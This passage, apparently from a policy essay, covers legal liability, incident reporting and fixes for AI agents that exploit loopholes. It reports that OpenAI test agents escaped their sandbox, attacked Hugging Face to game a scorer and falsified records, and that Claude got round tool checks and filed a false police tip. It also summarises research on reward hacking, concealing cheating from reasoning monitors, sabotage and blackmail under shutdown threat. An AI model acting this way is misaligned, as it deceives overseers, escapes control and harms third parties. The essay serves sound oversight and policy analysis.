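Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The first three candidates for liability below come from his discussion, and an insurer could cover the liability of any of them.

| Who pays | Means of preventing the exploit | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gives the agent its task and can set limits | Often small |
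| Deployer | Chooses the agent's tools, permissions and supervision | Varies from a shell company to a bank |
| Developer | Trains and tests the model | Usually large |
| Insurer | Sets premiums and conditions | Large, up to the policy limit |

In the kettle case the retailer is both user and deployer. The wholesaler's simplest claim is for the return of the £48,000. It could argue that its refund policy covers only kettles the retailer cannot sell, or that it paid by mistake. English and American courts generally make people return money paid to them by mistake, even if they did nothing wrong. The retailer would reply that the policy mentions damaged packaging and that the boxes were dented. To win, the wholesaler would not have to show that anyone foresaw the agent's plan. But the retailer would lose only its gain and some legal costs, so this claim raises the recovery share but does little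 to deter.

**Agency law** would also make the retailer liable for other harm the agent caused. A person who acts through a human agent is liable for wrongs that the agent had authority to commit, and that authority can be implied. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by morning and chooses a $150 courier over a $75 one. The assistant probably had authority, because a reasonable person could have believed that the boss would agree. It is less clear that an instruction to improve margins authorizes refunds on undamaged goods.

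The retailer might therefore say that its agent exceeded its authority. Kolt quotes a warning that this defence could let companies escape liability by failing to control their agents. But a retailer that learned about the claims and kept the money would probably have ratified them and lost the defence. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies from defending a civil claim by saying that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

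Kolt, like Desai and Riedl, uses agency law as a guide to the problems that new rules should solve. None of them would apply it directly to AI agents, because it assumes that the agent has agreed to act for someone, which software cannot do.

**Negligence** covers a failure to take reasonable care, for example in choosing, training or supervising an agent. It normally applies only to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents, whose behaviour is so hard to predict. The limit may be less of an obstacle than he fears, because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. The retailer could have foreseen that an agent with access to the refund form might overuse it, even without foreseeing the dented boxes. As experiments like SocioHack accumulate, developers will also find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected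 a model to look for loopholes.

The bigger obstacle is that loopholes tend to cause purely financial harm, and courts in England and America generally don't let strangers claim for that in negligence. A wholesaler with a contract has other options, but a competitor who loses sales because of someone else's exploit may have no claim.

Kolt also points out that if the law set the standard of care by expertise, and so expected more of specialised agents, large developers might avoid building them. Smaller companies with less money and weaker safeguards might build them instead.

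Under **strict liability**, the defendant pays even if it was careful, which avoids arguments about care. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets individuals claim for injury, property damage and some lost data, but does not let businesses claim for lost money. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT includes a strict liability claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case is about a chatbot, but a ruling could affect agents too. The state also wants OpenAI to hand over profits and seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

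Making developers strictly liable for every loophole would be harder to justify. A developer cannot read every contract that its customers' agents will encounter, and the deployer usually keeps the gain. Strict liability is easier to justify for behaviour that developers can probably change across all their customers through training, such as the copying that Claude Opus 5.5 avoided in Vaid's experiments. Developers can currently use their terms of service to shift much of the cost onto deployers.

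### Tracing an act to a person

A victim cannot bring these claims without knowing whom to sue. That requires evidence that a particular agent took the action, and a record of who was responsible for the agent. Kolt describes a proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues for real-time monitoring, logs, and agent identifiers, which would show that an AI agent was involved in an activity. A victim could use an identifier to find the deployer if a registry linked the two, as vehicle registries link number plates to car owners.

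Human agents have a reason to reveal whom they work for, because an agent who signs a contract without disclosing that they are acting for someone else is personally bound by it. Desai and Riedl note that this threat is useless against software, but a seller's interface can do better by rejecting any request that lacks the buyer's details. The agent then can't do business without identifying the buyer, so nobody has to punish it for leaving the details out.

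Identifiers would not always lead to someone who can pay. An agent can start other agents to help it, and each of those would also have to carry the original deployer's identifier. An agent that uses an ordinary website could hide its identifier by posing as a person. Even when the identifier correctly names the deployer, that deployer may be a company with no assets to collect, like the ones behind the snail farms.

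### Defendants too poor to pay

The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A fine can deter people only up to the amount they stand to lose. Suppose an exploit gains G, the chance of having to pay is p, and a court can reach at most A of the exploiter's money. However large the official fine, the expected cost cannot exceed p × A. Deterrence therefore requires

A > G / p

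To be deterred from taking the £48,000 in refunds, a deployer that expected a 50% chance of having to pay would need more than £96,000 in assets that the court could seize. At a 20% chance, it would need more than £240,000. If the owners of a shell company had withdrawn the refunds and left £5,000 in it, they would profit even if they were certain to be caught. AI could make this more common, since one person could cheaply run agents through dozens of companies.

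A bond secures money for compensation before the agent starts work. California, for example, requires licensed building contractors to hold a $25,000 bond, which customers can claim against if the work is defective. Legislators could require similar bonds from deployers whose agents move money or sign contracts. A £240,000 bond would be excessive for an honest shop with a small purchasing agent, so the amount would have to depend on what the agent could do. A deployer could lower the required amount by capping the agent's daily transactions, which would also reduce the possible gain from exploiting a loophole.

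Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would spread the cost. An insurer could charge deployers less if they kept logs and limited their agents' permissions. But insurers have little claims history for AI agents, and a flaw in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their liability policies.

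Insurance also works better for accidents than for profitable exploits. Liability policies usually exclude fines and the return of money the policyholder had no right to keep. If they covered both, a deployer could keep the gains from successful exploits and let its insurer pay for the failures. The retailer's insurer might reasonably pay to reconstruct the deleted inspection records, but the retailer should return the refunds itself.

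### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest current test of developer liability concerns the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The California Attorney General's Office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). The state sued on 16 November.

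California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about the risks. It is asking for a court order to stop the practices, repayment of victims' losses, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each responsible defendant.

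In its complaint, California tries to overcome the foreseeability problem by focusing on OpenAI's decisions instead of the agents' choices. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). This seems the right approach, because a company that can't predict which weakness an agent will find may still know that the agent can find one and that the barriers around it are weak. A court has yet to decide whether OpenAI knew this.

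The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. But California courts can also count misleading communications as separate violations, which led to a penalty of about $302m against Johnson & Johnson in a case about pelvic mesh implants. If a company cannot predict which method a court will use, it cannot easily compare the penalty with the cost of better safeguards.

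The investigation also shows that enforcement depends heavily on the defendant's records. California accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents and answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

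### The intent requirement and the bills to change it

Prosecutors have brought no criminal charges over the attack. The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, generally requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access. A company that gave an agent a permitted task can argue that no person intended the break-in. The Singapore courts faced a similar difficulty in *Quoine*, but they could at least ask what the programmer knew when he chose the price.

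*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed closing this gap. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, what their system could do and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Liability would then depend on how carefully the company acted rather than on what it intended.

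The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in December 2026. This is closer to strict liability and might cover some loophole exploits as well as hacking. Neither proposal is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The computer-crime bill would not help the wholesaler, because the retailer's agent used the retailer's own login to submit a form it had permission to use. Most loophole exploits involve no break-in. Prosecutors who turned to fraud law against Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers were hampered by the need to prove deception.

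### Structuring a company out of the rules

Companies can also look for loopholes in the laws meant to govern their agents. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls conduct on the border between avoidance and evasion "avoision". It sorts the possible strategies under the EU AI Act by what a company wants to escape. A company may try to stay outside the Act altogether, qualify for an exemption, or keep its system out of a more heavily regulated category.

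The Act's wording leaves room for each approach. It exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so a company could describe early commercial work as research. Some systems in sensitive fields avoid the high-risk category if they perform only a "narrow procedural task", which might encourage a company to split one agent into several tools that each look narrow. A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider, so it could try to keep each change just short of substantial, or have a thinly funded subsidiary make the change.

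Legislators could respond to deployers that use shell companies to avoid liability as Britain did with payroll companies, by making a solvent business in the chain liable when another fails to pay. If victims could claim from the developer whenever a deployer had no assets, developers would have a reason to check their customers and demand bonds from those that might be unable to pay. They might also turn away honest start-ups that could not afford a bond. The rule would do little about models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot choose who runs them.

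## Can an exploit be found and fixed across every copy of an agent?

A developer can change every copy of a model that runs on its own computers, sometimes within a day. Finding the exploit usually takes much longer. The developer also cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. A model trained not to use one exploit may still tend to look for others.

An exploit can be fixed only after someone notices it and reports it to a company that can act. That company then works out why the model behaved as it did, makes a change, and checks that it worked. In the kettle case, the wholesaler would probably notice first, because its refund bill would rise. It would complain to the retailer and might never learn who had developed the model.

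If 1,000 retailers ran agents built on the same model, many of those agents could discover the dented-box policy independently. The developer's help would be valuable because the developer could change all 1,000 agents together, whereas a tax authority usually has to pursue the users of a scheme one at a time.

### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it had designed to keep them off the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

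Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, they found a general method of cheating within four hours. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check, so the simpler method they already had would have worked.

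OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get onto the internet; around this time an internal team sees unauthorised access and message board activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 5–6 July | After agents crash a shared service, OpenAI rebuilds it and blocks the routes they had used |
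| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the main model's family and locked its weights |

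OpenAI stopped the tests a week after the attack on Hugging Face was over. The attack had wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, so OpenAI's response did little to limit the harm there.

OpenAI has since expanded the software that monitors its models' written reasoning. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. It believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but faster alerts would not have corrected the decision staff made on 27 June, when they had an alert, found the message board and still let the test continue.

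### Incidents that Anthropic found late

Anthropic took longer to find some of its own incidents. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside company's system during a hacking test. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the setup had left it online.

Anthropic missed this case when it searched about 141,000 records of such tests. Staff came across it in August while assembling material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case as serious as the four it already knew about.

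No tax authority could search past conduct on this scale. But the search relied on Claude to judge Claude's conduct. It also mainly covered Anthropic's own testing and training, so it reveals little about what customers' agents have done.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. The link shortening most resembles a legal loophole, because Claude got past the tool's check while defeating the check's purpose. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and it notified the government agencies involved.

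In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so an ordinary filter prevented the harm long before the developer responded.

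### Who must report an incident?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU AI Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
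| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, to a national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread violation or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

Under SB 53, a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A voluntary EU code sets deadlines for general-purpose models, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that use high-risk systems must tell the provider immediately about a serious incident.

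The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month. Until then, the reporting duty for high-risk systems applies to very little. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

These laws target serious harm, so they miss most loophole exploits. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records, but lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack meets the rest of that definition. The false police tip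 almost certainly does not meet it, and neither do the kettle refunds.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to models on the European market, but OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model played a smaller part.

All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or of its model's role. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a 15-day deadline would have expired more than seven months after the event. Reporting laws don't directly speed up detection, and a company that searches less carefully finds fewer incidents to report.

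### Diagnosis and the outside assessors

To diagnose a failure, investigators need reliable records and, ideally, access to the model. METR had difficulty with both at OpenAI. Its three investigators spent six days on site and had about 1,300 extremely long agent transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, although they describe those agents as often unreliable. They also used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made small falsifications because they expected the scorer to read them.

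The investigators also could not query the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented the investigators from testing what would have changed its behavior.

OpenAI decided which dates and questions METR could investigate, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, apart from the cases it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that it worried companies might stop inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its editorial decisions.

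Both companies have since given outsiders more regular access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. In November, OpenAI announced agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company, each within an agreed scope.

American regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. The examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. The examiners generally cannot publish what they find. The AI assessors can publish, but they work by agreement with the company and cannot order it to change anything.

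Their right to publish also has limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw five passages that the company had removed from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In a November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic argued that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but readers must accept METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence behind them.

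Stationing examiners permanently inside a company does not guarantee detection either. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6bn on derivatives trades in London, although dozens of government examiners worked inside the bank. But outside scrutiny has helped at least once, since Anthropic found the January incident only because it was preparing records for METR.

### Changing the model

The quickest repair is to rewrite the agent's instructions. Within minutes, the retailer could tell its agent to claim refunds only for kettles it cannot sell, but the agent might not comply. Removing the agent's access to the refund form would work even if the agent ignored its instructions, though it would also stop honest claims. Retraining can change the model's behaviour for every customer, but it takes longer and may affect other abilities. Withdrawing the model ends the exploit along with all of the model's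 useful work.

OpenAI used two of these methods in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o flatter users excessively. One likely cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which a model can earn by telling people what they want to hear. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and recognised the problem by the 27th, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It changed the model's instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

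A government can also force a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). According to Just Security, officials were worried about reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards. The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day.

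The Commerce Department later let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The government could not take back the Nvidia chips that had already reached China, but it could cut off access to these models within hours because customers had never held copies of them. Such a fast response leaves little time to check the decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that the government did not publish the order, and that a Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. Every customer lost access, including those who had done nothing wrong.

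Most of the response time in these companies' own incidents came before anyone made a change:

| Incident | Time to detect | Action afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | 2 days | New instructions within hours; old version back in about 2 days |
| Claude's test incident, January 2026 | About 7 months | New blocking software by the end of August |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | 12 days after agents got back online | Tests stopped the same day; models locked 3 days later |
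| False police tip, July 2026 | At most 81 days | Live web access suspended for internal evaluations by 9 October |

If OpenAI had halved its 12-day detection time, it would have discovered the Hugging Face attack on 14 July, a day after the break-in ended. To prevent the break-in, it would have had to notice within three days. Anthropic's new software is meant to avoid such a delay. When it detects a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

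None of these changes reaches a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can be downloaded. Alibaba can publish a better version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model in the SocioHack experiments, but cannot make anyone switch to it. Corporate lenders had a similar problem with old loan agreements, but those loans eventually fall due, whereas a downloaded model never expires. People who want to exploit loopholes would have the strongest reason to keep the old version, and they could also train out its safeguards. The main advantage of an open model here is that outside researchers can study it without the developer's permission.

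### Does retraining remove the tendency?

A fix can close one route without making the agent less inclined to look for another. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had used, but the fix failed within about a day of the tests resuming. The company had trained some of those agents while the earlier message board existed, and they soon built a new one.

Developers retrain models to change the inclination itself, with partial success. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason about a set of principles against covert actions, such as lying about their work or secretly breaking a rule. When the models were tested in situations unlike those in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

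This is a large improvement, but at a rate of 0.4%, a service handling a million comparable tasks a day would still have 4,000 failures a day. The retrained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) shows that learning to cheat on tasks can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat and trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety tools, though it hadn't been trained to do any of these things. When asked to work on software for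 detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

After standard safety training on conversations, this model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The wider misbehaviour then fell by 75% to 90%, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with being malicious. But it still cheated on almost all of the tasks, so this remedy would not satisfy the wholesaler.

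Training can also teach a model to conceal an exploit. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating, while one that read only its actions caught 60%. When they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. A developer that penalises a model for what a monitor detects in its reasoning may therefore lose its best way to detect exploits.

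Success on one test may not carry over to a different kind of misconduct. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of simulated scenarios that threatened its continued operation or its goals. Anthropic's models have had perfect scores on this test since Claude Haiku 4.5, according to The Jerusalem Post. Yet Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The blackmail test clearly did not cover everything the model might do, but the false tip does not show that the retraining failed, because the two failures are very different. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has since published studies of other failures in leading models, including altering records and hiding a code change.

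Developers can learn more from a test by varying the original incident. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software during a test, and 15 outside parties installed it, according to SecurityWeek. The model might have attacked only because it believed the targets were simulated. To test this, Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real and ran the model again. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm but still attacked. Anthropic reports that models trained since then behave considerably better in this respect.

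A model that passes n independent tests without failing could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.6%. To show that a repaired model fails less than once in a million actions, a developer would need it to pass all of about three million tests that resembled its customers' work. Few developers could design that many realistic tests for each exploit, so developers have to keep checking the model after customers start using it.
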